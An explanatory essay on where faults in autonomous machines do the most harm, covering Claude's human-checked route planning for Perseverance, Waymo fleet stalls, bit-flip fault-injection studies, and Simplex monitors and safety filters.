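1. Engineers gave Claude data and experience from years of rover driving. Claude analysed high-resolution images from orbit, together with slope data, and identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples.
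2. Claude joined ten-metre segments into a continuous path, reviewed its draft and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a language made for Mars rovers.
3. The engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover. This simulation checked more than 500,000 variables, including the rover's projected positions, and looked for hazards.
4. Human drivers reviewed the plans and made small changes. Images taken from the ground, which Claude had not received, gave a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor. The drivers split the route there more precisely than Claude had.
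5. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. The second drive took two and a half hours.

Claude planned almost all of the route, but NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* shows that on 10 December human drivers planned the first short stretch, using the rover's own images. ENav steered the rover between waypoints. It scans the ground up to 15 metres ahead, according to Mars Daily, then compares several possible paths and picks one inside the keep-in zones.

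ENav can correct a waypoint plan that leads too close to a boulder, but it offers much less protection against sand. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (Chiu, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) explains that ENav assesses ground by its shape, so it can accept smooth ground on which the wheels slip badly. The one correction that Anthropic describes concerned sand, the hazard ENav was least able to handle. At its pace on 10 December, the rover would have covered about 65 metres in the time it takes a picture to reach Earth and a command to come back.

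The drives show that a language model can plan a usable route on Mars when people and a simulator check it. Two drives are too few to estimate an error rate, and nobody drove an unchecked route for comparison. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the method, reports that the engineers estimate it will halve planning time.

Chiu and colleagues are trying to add knowledge of slip to the rover's own planner. They trained a network on 45 kilometres of Perseverance's driving to predict slip from camera images. For each point in the image, the hazard score is

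max(q₅₀, q₉₀ − q₁₀)

where q₅₀ is the median prediction of slip and q₉₀ − q₁₀ the spread between a high and a low prediction. Ground therefore becomes expensive if the network expects slip or if it is unsure. The score goes into ENav's cost map, and the search itself stays as it was.

On Martian drives held back from training, the network flagged about 70% of the hazardous points, and 84% of the points it flagged were hazardous. The data contain few examples of severe slip because the rover has seldom experienced it. The researchers also tested the planner on a full-size rover on Earth, but mostly on flat ground with large rocks, so that test provides little evidence about slip.

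### Spirit and the point of no return

Human planners make the same kind of mistake. In late September 2024, Perseverance began to climb Summerland Trail, a slope on the rim of Jezero Crater. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the planning team had judged the route simple because the slope was moderate and the ground looked like soil that rovers had crossed before. The soil turned out to be much looser, and drive after drive stopped early because the wheels slipped too much. The drivers tried going across the slope and driving backwards, and eventually got the rover to the northern side, where rocks showed through the soil and the wheels gripped better. The climb took about three weeks.

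On 8 April 2009, the Spirit rover stopped about 2 metres from a spot the team later named Troy, according to JPL's *Spirit Close to "Troy," Sol 1871*. On its next drive, on 23 April, it broke through a crust into soft sand. When the team tried to drive it out, the wheels slipped and dug in. By 6 May they were partly buried, as *NASA to Begin Attempts to Free Sand-Trapped Mars Rover* (2009) reports. Engineers then spent months testing escape strategies on Earth and began new attempts in November. On 26 January 2010, NASA announced that Spirit would no longer be a mobile robot (*Now a Stationary Research Platform*, 2010).

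Spirit had no neural network choosing its route, but a learned planner working from the same images could have missed the crust too. The team had nine months to think between the first sinking and the announcement, but the time was of little use because the rover could no longer be freed from early on, perhaps from the first day. The motors worked as commanded throughout, and driving them dug the rover in deeper.

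For a rover, this deadline is better measured in distance than in time. Perseverance is designed to be able to free itself even after its wheels have turned through 20 metres without moving it forward. On one stretch of featureless ground, where its cameras often failed to measure slip, the drivers therefore required a successful measurement every 20 metres. They accepted such a wide gap partly because the soil there was firm.

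Planning is slow enough to leave time for repeating calculations, which helps catch hardware faults. Perseverance can find its position by matching its own images to a map made from orbit, but the fast processor that does this has no protection against radiation. Maimone and colleagues found at least 46 memory bits in it that flip within seconds. The rover now avoids the faulty memory, runs the calculation at least twice, and accepts a position only if two results agree to within about 10 centimetres. On 2 February 2026, the first run failed a memory check and the next two agreed. A motor controller with a millisecond per command would hardly have time to do this. Repeating the calculation would not have helped Spirit, because a second run on the same images would have produced the same route.

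### Language models as task planners

Developers increasingly use language models as task planners because these models can break a loose instruction such as "clear the table" into subtasks without a hand-written rule for every household. The model outputs text, which other software converts into goals for the lower levels.

*GN0* (2026), a paper on robots that navigate by spoken or written instruction, includes a typical prompt. The model receives the robot's current view, a mosaic of earlier views, an overhead map and a map of passable ground. It must return the current position and 12 future waypoints in a strict data format, with each coordinate a whole number from 0 to 999.

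A program can easily check that the answer has 13 points in the right format, but it is harder to check that they are the right points. On a map 20 metres wide, one coordinate unit is 2 centimetres, so a model that outputs 712 instead of 412 moves the waypoint 6 metres. The format check would accept either number. Checking against the map of passable ground would catch a waypoint inside a wall, but not one in the wrong room.

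When a planner chooses the wrong subtask, the lower levels can carry it out correctly and the task still fails. For example, a household robot's planner might output "put the bowl in the cupboard" when the leftover food in the bowl should go in the fridge. If the movement takes 20 seconds on a robot built like Helix 02, System 1 issues 4,000 sets of joint targets and System 0 issues 20,000 rounds of motor commands. All of these can be correct for the subtask. The robot keeps its balance, grips the bowl firmly and closes the door, but the food spoils because it is not in the fridge. A planner can also leave out a step that a later one depends on, such as opening the door, or choose an object that the robot cannot lift. These errors tend to show up because a lower level fails to carry out the subtask.

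Longer plans give more chances for error. If each subtask independently has a 98% chance of being right, a plan of ten subtasks has an 82% chance of being entirely right. A planner that receives a new image after each subtask can correct some mistakes, if the image shows them and the actions can be reversed.

The effect of a fault also depends on how much of the plan the model writes. In *OWLS*, the vision-language model only supplies scores, and the search must still find a connected path that avoids obstacles. A model that writes waypoints directly is not restricted in this way unless its developers add restrictions, as JPL did with its simulator and keep-in zones.

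### Faults shared by a fleet

Robotaxis in one fleet share their software, maps and support staff, so one event can affect hundreds of them at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they can go and wait for the answer.

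Waymo (2026) described the events in a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area, with no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal, answers took longer, and some cars stood still at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed most of it the next day.

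The cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. In over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo notes that the count includes stops with other causes, such as congestion. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) also reports that the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day.

The trouble came late and then grew quickly because a backlog builds only when requests arrive faster than remote workers can answer them. Waymo's filing gives no such figures, but suppose the workers can answer 10 requests a minute. If 9 arrive each minute, waits are short. If 12 arrive, the queue grows by 2 a minute, so after an hour it holds 120 requests and a new one waits 12 minutes. A support team that is large enough for independent requests can be far too small when one event triggers many at once. Stanford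 CIS, a centre for law and technology, notes that some robotaxis also blocked others. Clearing a jam may therefore mean freeing particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car separately.

The power cut was mainly a fault in manoeuvre decision, because the cars were on suitable roads and did not decide to cross. Two later events in the Waymo fleet have a stronger claim to be routing faults:

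| Event | Immediate cause | Part played by routing |
|---|---|---|
| Power cut, December 2025 | Cars waited at dark lights for remote confirmation | Small: trips into the area continued for hours |
| Fireworks, July 2026 | Crowds, traffic and unexpected closures left cars with no way out | Probably large: the routes depended on roads that had closed |
| Route 101, November 2026 | Three cars entered the same construction closure | Unclear: a current map or better perception could have kept them out |

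SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* describes the fireworks case. About a dozen cars got stuck near the Golden Gate Bridge on 4 July 2026, some for so long that their batteries ran out. The missing road closure thus led to a second broken constraint, battery charge. Tow trucks removed several cars. One car caught fire after driving over fireworks, but nobody was hurt.

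Waymo's changes after the power cut also apply to the whole fleet. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights now triggers an alert, and staff can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there need fewer confirmations.

Fleets can also create a routing fault that a single car cannot. Suppose each of two roads takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 10 cars on it. If 200 cars receive the same prediction and all choose the first road, each takes 40 minutes, while an even split would take 30. The second road then appears empty in live traffic data, so the next 200 cars all choose it. The 2ε limit still holds for one car when the other cars' choices are fixed, but it does not limit how much time the fleet loses when its own choices make the predictions wrong.

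### Are route faults only inconvenient?

On most trips, a fault in route planning adds little danger, because a robotaxi on a poor route still keeps its lane and brakes for pedestrians. A detour that makes the trip 10% longer raises the risk of a crash by only about 10% if the roads are equally safe. There is usually time to notice the fault and correct it with a new route.

That argument assumes that the machine can turn back and that the lower levels can handle every place along the way. Spirit could not turn back. A car sent down a flooded road depends on perception and the lower levels to stop it, and in San Antonio they did not.

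The argument also covers only the machine and its passengers. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises an investigation of city records by the magazine Fast Company, reports that one stalled Waymo held up an ambulance for 40 minutes during the power cut, and that another held up a fire crew for several minutes on its way to the burning substation. In its filing, Waymo mentions two cars that emergency workers moved by hand, but declines to speculate about the effect on their work. Routing was not the main cause that day, but cars trapped by a bad route would block a street in the same way.

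A stopped car is normally in a safe state, but that depends on what else is happening in the city. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns of hundreds of stalled robotaxis in an earthquake, flood or fire. The outage also knocked out mobile networks, which remote workers need to reach the cars. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman argues that after the cars failed in a blackout, regulators should demand proof that they can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety agency, wants regulators to require backup remote operations. In an earthquake, roads may close faster than anyone can update the map, and every car in the fleet would be planning with the same outdated map.

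## Whether faults are worse at the bottom or at the top

Faults at one control level can be worse than faults at another in two ways. Each fault may be more likely to do serious harm, or faults may simply occur more often. Over a year of operation,

expected harm = number of faults × probability that a fault leads to harm × average severity

The usual arguments about levels concern the middle probability. Most experiments also measure only that probability, because the researchers decide how many faults to introduce.

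### The case against the lowest levels

The argument that faults in motor control and path tracking are worse has three premises, and each of them meets an objection:

1. Harm follows quickly. A small steering error can take a car out of its lane in under a second, which leaves no time for a person or a new route. But the error has to last that long, and a fast controller has dozens of chances to correct itself first.
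2. Commands go straight to the actuators, so no other program can stop a wrong one. However, motor lag absorbs most of a brief error, and some machines have a limiter in between, like the one on NASA's F-15.
3. No level below can correct the error. A planner's dangerous path may still trigger emergency braking, whereas a wrong brake pressure simply acts on the wheels. Yet correction does not have to come from below, because the same controller measures the result and compensates in its next output.

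All three objections fail if the controller has frozen or keeps repeating its error. The argument is therefore strong for lasting faults, especially on a machine that falls over without control, and weak for brief ones.

### The case against the highest levels

The opposite argument, that faults in planning are worse, also has three premises:

1. Outputs stay in force for a long time, so one wrong decision shapes thousands of commands. A long hold time matters only if harm arrives within it, though. A car that follows a poor route for half an hour usually loses nothing but time.
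2. The lower levels carry out a wrong decision accurately. This is not true of every decision, because some lower levels reject certain orders. The Perseverance rover's onboard planner, for example, treats a keep-out zone as impassable whatever the waypoints require.
3. The error looks normal to monitors at the lower levels. A monitor that checks the decision against the scene can still detect it, and a slow decision leaves time for the check.

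Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Body and Soul*, tested such a monitor on a simulated kitchen robot. The robot used a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot actions. A separate vision-language model checked the images every few seconds and intervened when the robot made no progress or went for the wrong object. In 200 scenes, the monitor raised the success rate from 57.5% to 70.5%. It rescued 37 of the 85 runs that had failed without it, but 11 of the 115 runs that had succeeded without it failed with it.

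One scene also shows that a lower level does not always carry out its instructions. The robot was supposed to put a vegetable peeler on a cutting board but was making no progress. The monitor sent the controlling network an instruction in words to move the green-handled peeler, and the network delivered a knife. The monitor itself then moved the gripper to the peeler.

Each argument holds for errors that last long enough to cause harm. A frozen balance controller and a route through a flooded road are examples, but a single wrong torque and a ten-minute detour are not. Fault-injection experiments can measure how often errors at each level last long enough to cause harm.

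### Single bit flips in a drone

In *MAVFI*, Hsiao, Wan and colleagues (2021) flew a simulated drone past scattered obstacles to a destination. They made 100 flights without faults. For each software component they made another 100, and in each of these they flipped one bit, once, in the result of a single processor instruction.

Faults in planning and control lengthened the drone's flights by up to 57.3% and lowered its success rate by up to 8%, while faults in mapping had almost no effect. The drone's map divides space into small cells and marks each one as free or occupied. If a flip turns one occupied cell into a free one, the cells around it still mark the obstacle. A planned waypoint has no such redundancy, so a wrong coordinate can send the drone in the wrong direction until it meets an obstacle, stops and plans again. In one flight, a planning fault added 24.5% to the flight time.

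One perception component, the collision check, was an exception. It condenses the whole map into a few numbers, such as the time to the next collision, and an error there can cause needless replanning or a crash. The amount of redundant data therefore explains the result better than the level does.

Planning and control were both sensitive to faults, so the experiment does not clearly support either argument about levels. It also did not test the lowest level. "Control" here means path tracking by a PID controller. A separate microcontroller handled the low-level flight commands, and the researchers injected no faults into it. Most of the components were classical. The planners, for instance, search for a path by growing a tree of random branches, so the results do not show how a learned planner would respond to a flipped bit.

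A drop of 8 percentage points between two sets of 100 flights is only about twice as large as chance typically produces, and it is the largest drop among several components. The evidence that flips do harm at all is stronger. Hsiao and colleagues flew 300 more flights with a fault in each of four environments, with the faults divided equally among perception, planning and control:

| Environment | Success without a fault | Success with one flipped bit |
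|---|---|---|
| Farm, no obstacles | 100% | 97.3% |
| Factory | 100% | 91.7% |
| Sparse obstacles | 95% | 88.3% |
| Dense obstacles | 85% | 75.3% |

The loss ranged from 2.7 to 9.7 points, so the surroundings mattered about as much as the choice of component. A drone on the wrong path can still reach its destination in open country, but the same detour may end in a collision among dense obstacles.

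### Changed commands in a car

The study of hardware faults by Wan and colleagues is often useful to the case against the lowest levels. For the driving program Autoware, they measured how often an error in one component changed the program's final output. They report this error propagation rate for three control components, which pass the command along in this order:

| Component | Task | Errors that changed the final output |
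|---|---|---|
| pure_pursuit | Steers toward a point on the path ahead | 20.3% |
| twist_filter | Smooths and limits the command | 70.8% |
| twist_gate | Passes the chosen command to the vehicle | 80.2% |

The closer a component is to the actuators, the less software remains to correct or mask an error. This supports the premise that low-level commands reach the actuators unchecked. The measure records only whether the output changed, not by how much or with what result, so it does not show that the errors are dangerous. Almost any error that persists in the last component will change the output.

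For a drone, Wan and colleagues counted failed missions instead. No perception component caused more than 3.6% of missions to fail, and the average failure rate for planning and control was more than twice that for perception. They chose the stricter measure for cars because a slight change in a command could cause a crash in traffic, while a drone usually has more room. This assumption is reasonable, but the experiment did not test it.

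These rates also don't measure where flips occur. If radiation strikes at random moments, it is more likely to hit a component that computes for longer. In the car, perception and localisation took 127 milliseconds per cycle and control took 2, so perception and localisation would have about 64 times as many flips. In the drone, sensing and mapping accounted for 79% of the computing time. If a fault in planning or control were twice as likely to end the mission as one in sensing or mapping, sensing and mapping would still cause nearly two-thirds of all failures. This estimate ignores differences between processors, but it shows that faults in one component can each be more likely to end the mission and still cause fewer failures overall.

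### How rarely random faults become dangerous

*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* also records whether the car ends up in danger. Its fault-injection program, DriveFI, ran two industrial driving systems, Nvidia's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo, in simulation. The paper counts a hazard when the car comes within 1 metre of an obstacle in its path or drifts 0.8 metres from the middle of its lane.

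The 5,000 random fault injections, made over several weeks, caused no hazards. Only 1.93% of single bit flips changed a command to the steering, throttle or brakes, and the car recovered every time. Another 7.35% made the software crash or hang. The share of changed commands is far below the 20% to 80% in Autoware because these flips could hit any part of the graphics processor's calculations, and most hit far from the final output.

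Lasting faults were more serious. In one run with DriveAV, the researchers corrupted the throttle for 30 consecutive camera frames, or about 4 seconds, and the car then braked until it had undone the effect. In a run with Apollo, a throttle stuck at its maximum for 30 frames caused a hazard because the car no longer had time to stop. So a low-level error of the same length can be harmless or dangerous, depending on when it occurs.

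The researchers also ranked Apollo's outputs by how often lasting faults brought the car closer to an obstacle, or farther from the middle of its lane, than in any fault-free run:

| Corrupted output | Level | Simulations beyond the fault-free range |
|---|---|---|
| Steering angle | Control | 46% |
| Lane classification | Perception | 43% |
| Obstacle classification | Perception | 10% |
| Throttle | Control | 7% |

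The severity of the faults does not follow the control levels. Steering and lane errors, which move the car sideways, rank worst, and the two errors that affect its distance from the vehicle or pedestrian ahead rank last. This may be partly because the car's sideways position hardly varied in fault-free runs, so even a small drift counted.

Random testing found no dangerous single fault, but some exist. DriveFI searched for them with a statistical model of how each fault would affect the car. It used the safety margin

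δ = d_safe − d_stop

where d_safe is how far the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is how far it needs to stop. A fault is critical if δ is positive without it and zero or negative with it. In one example, a car is travelling at 33.5 metres per second when another vehicle cuts in and δ shrinks from 20 metres to 2. If the throttle command jumps from 0.2 to 0.6 at that moment, even full braking comes too late.

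Three driving scenarios with Apollo gave about 295,000 candidate faults, each of which replaced one output with a wrong value for a single frame. The search selected 561 of them in under four hours, and 460 of those led to a hazard in simulation. All 460 occurred in 68 of the 7,200 frames, such as when a pedestrian first entered the car's model of the world or when the car began to brake. Critical faults occurred in both control and perception. The throttle accounted for 24% of them, the input to the PID controller for 18%, and the combined sensors' classification of an obstacle for 15%.

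### The reverse order in a learned agent

*CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found that the planner was by far the more fragile part of JARVIS-1, a software agent that plays Minecraft. In this computer game, a character gathers materials and makes tools. The planner is a language model that breaks a task, such as making a stone pickaxe, into subtasks. A smaller network then chooses the character's action at each step.

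The researchers wanted to save energy by running such systems at a lower voltage, which causes calculation errors. They imitated these errors by flipping bits in the results of the networks' matrix multiplications at a fixed rate. With errors in the planner alone, success collapsed at about one flipped bit in 50 million. With errors in the controller alone, success held up until about one in 10,000, so by this measure the planner was about 5,000 times as sensitive.

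The contrast with the drone has several possible causes, because the two experiments had little in common:

| | Drone of Hsiao and colleagues | Game agent of Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Classical path search | Language model, 7.9 billion weights |
| Controller | PID | Neural network, 61 million weights |
| Fault | One flipped bit per flight | Flips at a fixed rate in every calculation |
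| When a new plan comes | When the drone has to avoid an obstacle | When a subtask remains unfinished after 600 steps |
| Effect of one bad control step | The drone may leave its path | The character loses a fraction of a second |

The clearest argument that faults are worse at the highest levels is that they last longer there. A wrong subtask can occupy the controller for 20 seconds, or 600 steps at 30 steps a second, before the planner runs again, while the controller replaces its own output at every step. The agent fails if it has not finished the task within 12,000 steps, so 20 useless subtasks can use up the whole attempt.

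**Activation outliers.** The language model was also more likely to produce a wrong output in the first place. Activations are the numbers that one layer of a network passes to the next. Many networks rescale them between layers:

y_i = (x_i − μ) / σ

where μ is the average of the layer's numbers and σ measures their spread. In large language models, a few activations are far larger than the rest. A hardware error in this range can shift μ or σ, and with them every number in the layer. In one example, an error moved μ in the planner from 5.36 to 9.93. In the controller, whose activations are more even, a comparable error moved σ only from 7.05 to 7.21.

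Two remedies help to separate these explanations. The researchers set any result outside the normal range to zero, and they transformed the planner's weights so that the large activations spread over many numbers. With both changes, the planner succeeded in 85.6% of trials with the stone pickaxe even when one bit in a hundred flipped. Its subtasks stayed in force as long as before, because the rule for calling the planner had not changed. The collapse at 2×10⁻⁸ must therefore have come mainly from the way errors spread inside the network. A wrong subtask does more harm when it is held for a long time, but the protected planner rarely produced one.

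The amount of arithmetic can't account for a difference of 5,000. One planner call takes about 52 times as many operations as one controller step, which creates more chances for error, but over 600 steps the controller does about 11 times as much arithmetic as one planner call.

A Minecraft character does not have to keep its balance, so most wrong actions only leave it slightly out of place, and the next action can correct that. In the growth formula, the growth rate *a* is then near zero. A real biped with a damaged balance controller could fall long before a planner's 20 seconds were up.

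Even in the game, the controller's tolerance for errors depended on the task. Errors had little effect while the character was looking for trees, but they could ruin the chopping, which takes a series of well-aimed strikes. Success at mining logs and stone dropped abruptly above an error rate of 10⁻⁴, while success at hunting chickens and collecting wool declined gradually.

The experiment therefore shows that a language-model planner can be the weakest part of a system whose body tolerates errors, but not that planners are weaker than controllers in general. To find out how much of the reversal comes from the network and how much from the game, researchers would have to put the same flips into a learned planner and a classical planner on the same drone.

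### What bit flips say about networks that misjudge

Bit flips are hardware faults, but the better-known accidents with learned components happened on working hardware. Bit-flip experiments are still informative about functional insufficiencies, because the rest of the machine responds to a wrong value in the same way regardless of its cause. If a planner tolerates a wrong obstacle distance caused by a bit flip, it will also tolerate the same wrong distance caused by a network's error. The experiments in which Nascimento and colleagues injected hallucinations rely on the same fact.

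The comparison breaks down in four respects:

- **Duration.** Misjudgements usually last longer than flips, and in DriveFI's random and fixed injections only faults that lasted for several frames caused hazards.
- **Plausibility.** Hsiao and colleagues found that flips in a number's sign and exponent do the most harm. They often produce absurd values, which a simple range check can reject. A network that overlooks a van reports an ordinary empty lane.
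- **Timing.** A random flip has less than a 1% chance of falling in one of DriveFI's 68 critical frames. A network with a weakness for pedestrians fails exactly when a pedestrian appears.
- **Frequency.** Researchers decide how many bits to flip, so their results cannot show how often a network will misjudge a scene.

All but the last of these differences tend to make flips look safer than misjudgements. They matter most for perception, which was the most robust part in the flip experiments on cars and drones. In the Tempe crash, perception errors lasted for more than four seconds just before the impact.

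### Wrong outputs on working hardware

*MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used errors closer to misjudgements. It added random shifts to one component's output at a time in 100 simulated drives that normally ended safely with Pylot, an open-source driving program. Shifting the points of the planned path by up to 10 centimetres made 3% of drives fail, and shifting them by up to half a metre made 31% fail. The same shifts in the predicted paths of other road users made 1% and 17% fail.

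This is one of the few direct comparisons of equal errors at neighbouring stages, and the stage nearer the actuators was more sensitive. A likely reason is that a wrong prediction matters only if the other vehicle comes near, while a wrong path always moves the car. Random shifts also partly cancel out, so they understate the effect of a misjudgement.

Wang and colleagues then examined collisions that arose without any injected error. Two existing test programs, which varied the traffic and weather until Pylot crashed, produced 363 collisions. Only 5 came from control alone. The researchers could not assign 237 of them to a single component, typically because several components had made errors. Their own program, which searches for failures of one chosen component, found an average of 75.3 collisions due to prediction, 71.7 due to planning, 55.3 due to perception and 14.3 due to control.

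Control comes last in this count, although Wan and colleagues found it the most sensitive to bit flips. Both results can hold because a collision count depends on how often a component goes wrong as well as how much damage each error does, and tracking a path at ordinary speeds is easier than predicting what other drivers will do. The count is also specific to Pylot, and a program with better prediction and worse tracking would produce a different order.

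Research on robot arms shows how much the ranking of the levels can vary. Several groups have sorted failed attempts into wrong decisions, such as choosing the wrong object or the wrong order of steps, and failed movements, such as a missed grasp. Shen and colleagues audited 193 failures of the network Xiaomi-Robotics-1. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) covers 150 trials of the vision-language-action model π0.5 and 150 of a system called TiPToP. *Atomic Policy* (2026) reports on real robots in which a vision-language model plans and checks the steps and a learned policy carries them out.

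| System | Failures examined | Wrong decision | Failed movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 125 | 99% | 1% |
| TiPToP | 77 | 91% | 9% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 193 | 43% | 53% |
| Atomic Policy | 31 | 19% | 81% |

(The remaining 4% for Xiaomi-Robotics-1 were mostly attempts that ran out of time.)

The differences largely reflect which part of each system is weaker. Atomic Policy has a planner that detects mistakes and retries, so most of its remaining failures are in the hand. The counting method also matters, because the figures for π0.5 and TiPToP record only the first error that the robot could not recover from. This can hide weaknesses in movement, since a robot that reaches for the wrong cup never attempts the right grasp.

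Replacing one level with a perfect substitute gives a fairer comparison. *EDITH* (2026) describes a robot that infers what a person wants from their gaze and gestures. The paper compares the robot's success when its upper level chooses the subtasks with its success when it is given correct ones. The difference measures the upper level's failures, and any failures that remain with correct subtasks come from the lower level. On average the upper level caused more failures, but on some tasks the lower level did.

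Some failures involve both levels. In *Mind2Act World*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave robots three groups of simulated tasks. The best system succeeded in 52.7% of attempts when the task required memory and simple movements, and in 39.0% when it required precise movements but no difficult decisions. If these success rates were independent, it would have succeeded in about 21% of tasks that needed both abilities, but it succeeded in only 12.0%. The combined tasks also have more steps, which may explain part of the shortfall. The simulation paused while this system was computing, so the test could not detect commands that would have arrived too late on a real robot.

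None of these counts includes severity, the last term in the formula for expected harm. Most missed grasps leave an object on the table. In one failure that Shen and colleagues describe, a robot asked to turn on the rear-left burner of a stove moved skillfully but turned on the front-left one.

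## Monitors and fallbacks at each level

A wrong output does no harm if another component rejects it in time. A monitor is a separate check that can reject or override a component's output, and a fallback is the simpler controller or action that then takes over. Engineers paired monitors with fallbacks before robots had neural networks, but the pairing matters more now because nobody can prove how a large network will behave in every situation.

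### The Simplex design

Many monitors follow a pattern known as Simplex, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about 20 years earlier. An advanced controller, which can be a neural network, does the work in normal operation. A verified controller stands by. It may be slower or less precise, but it is simple enough for engineers to prove that it keeps the machine safe. A switch, which engineers also verify, decides which controller's command reaches the actuators. In every control period, the parts work as follows:

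1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The switch predicts the state that the machine would reach by carrying out this command for one period.
3. It checks whether the verified controller could still keep the machine safe from that state.
4. If so, the command goes to the actuators. Otherwise the verified controller takes over immediately.

The takeover works because the previous period's check confirmed that the verified controller can handle the machine's current state. A machine that starts in such a state therefore stays safe whatever the advanced controller does, as long as the predictions are right.

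*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which currently break no safety limit, from recoverable states, from which the verified controller can also avoid breaking one later. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car travelling at 100 mph (160 km/h) two feet (60 centimetres) from a wall. The car's state is admissible because it has not hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash. A switch that waits until a limit is broken acts too late, as the first safeguard for NASA's F-15 did in simulation.

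The advanced controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 during a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision avoidance system projects the path of a standard recovery and compares it with a terrain map. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

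### The switching condition for braking

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the fallback can be to brake at a deceleration b after a response time t. At speed v and distance d, the car's state is recoverable if

d ≥ v·t + v²/(2b)

The test vehicle of Wan and colleagues travels at 5.6 metres per second, has a computing delay of 164 milliseconds, and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. It covers 0.92 metres before the brakes act and 3.92 metres while braking, or about 4.8 metres in total.

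The switch has to apply the condition to the predicted state. Suppose the switch runs every 100 milliseconds and the network outputs an acceleration command of 2 metres per second squared. After one period, the car would be 0.57 metres closer to the obstacle, travelling at 5.8 metres per second, and would need 5.2 metres to stop. The switch should therefore reject the command if the obstacle is less than about 5.7 metres away. At 5.5 metres, the car can still stop comfortably if it brakes immediately, but not if it accelerates for 100 milliseconds first.

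The monitor's computing time also lengthens the stopping distance. If commands wait 100 milliseconds for the check, the car travels another 0.56 metres and needs 5.4 metres to stop. To stop within the original 4.8 metres, it would have to drive at 5.3 metres per second instead of 5.6.

### From the proof to the real robot

The switch also needs a rule for handing control back. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, combine both rules for a delivery robot on a pavement. The advanced controller is in charge if

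x′ ∈ S and t ≥ t_s + T_d

where x′ is the predicted state, S the set of recoverable states, t_s the time of the last takeover and T_d a waiting time. In all other cases, the verified controller drives. Without the waiting time, rapid switching could make the robot unstable even if each controller would be stable alone.

A later version, presented in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026), replaced the waiting time with a check that the robot has returned close to its path. The researchers also measured how well the guarantee held on hardware. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path. To create a fault, they reversed the advanced controller's turn command so that it steered the wrong way.

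In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, looking one control period ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. The researchers then used a more realistic simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, and finally the real robot. The table gives the largest deviation on circular tracks.

| How far ahead the switch predicts | Realistic simulation | Real robot |
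|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds (one period) | 3.3 m | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 1.2 m | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.8 m | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.5 m | 0.7 m |

The proof left out slip and motor delay, so the real robot kept moving away from its path after the verified controller took over. A longer prediction time makes the switch happen earlier, which leaves room for this deviation. But the researchers found the 0.75-second value by trial, so the real robot's protection depends on testing as well as on the proof.

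The switch also supervised a neural network trained on recordings of a human driving. In three runs on an urban track, with a prediction horizon of 0.6 seconds, the robot stayed within 41 centimetres of the path, and the verified controllers took over about once per run. Because the network drove well, these runs mainly show that the switch rarely intervenes unnecessarily.

The check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst. That is fast enough for a path-tracking controller with a 50-millisecond period, but the worst case would delay four commands in a motor controller that runs 1,000 times a second.

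The check is fast because the researchers computed the recoverable states in advance, which took about 100 minutes for each setting of the verified controller. Their model has only two variables, the sideways deviation and the heading error, but Hobbs and colleagues note that such calculations do not generally scale to complex machines. The alternative is to simulate the fallback while the machine is running, as the F-16 does, but a long simulated manoeuvre is more sensitive to noise and to errors in the model.

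*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system whose checks during operation remove the need for a verified fallback, so the fallback can be a neural network too. In one case study, networks provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16s, although they occasionally issued unsafe commands.

### Filters that adjust a command

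A switch replaces the whole command, while a safety filter changes it only as far as necessary. Many filters use a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

where α is a positive constant. The machine may approach the edge, but it has to do so more slowly the closer it gets. Among the allowed commands, the filter picks the one closest to the network's proposal.

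For the car, h can be the distance left over after braking, d − v²/(2b), if we ignore the response time. An acceleration of a then gives dh/dt = −v − v·a/b, and the condition becomes

a ≤ b·(α·h/v − 1)

With α = 1 per second and the test vehicle's speed and brakes, the limits are:

| Distance to the obstacle | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 15.1 m | 11.2 m | 4 m/s² |
| 9.5 m | 5.6 m | 0 |
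| 6.7 m | 2.8 m | −2 m/s² (half braking) |
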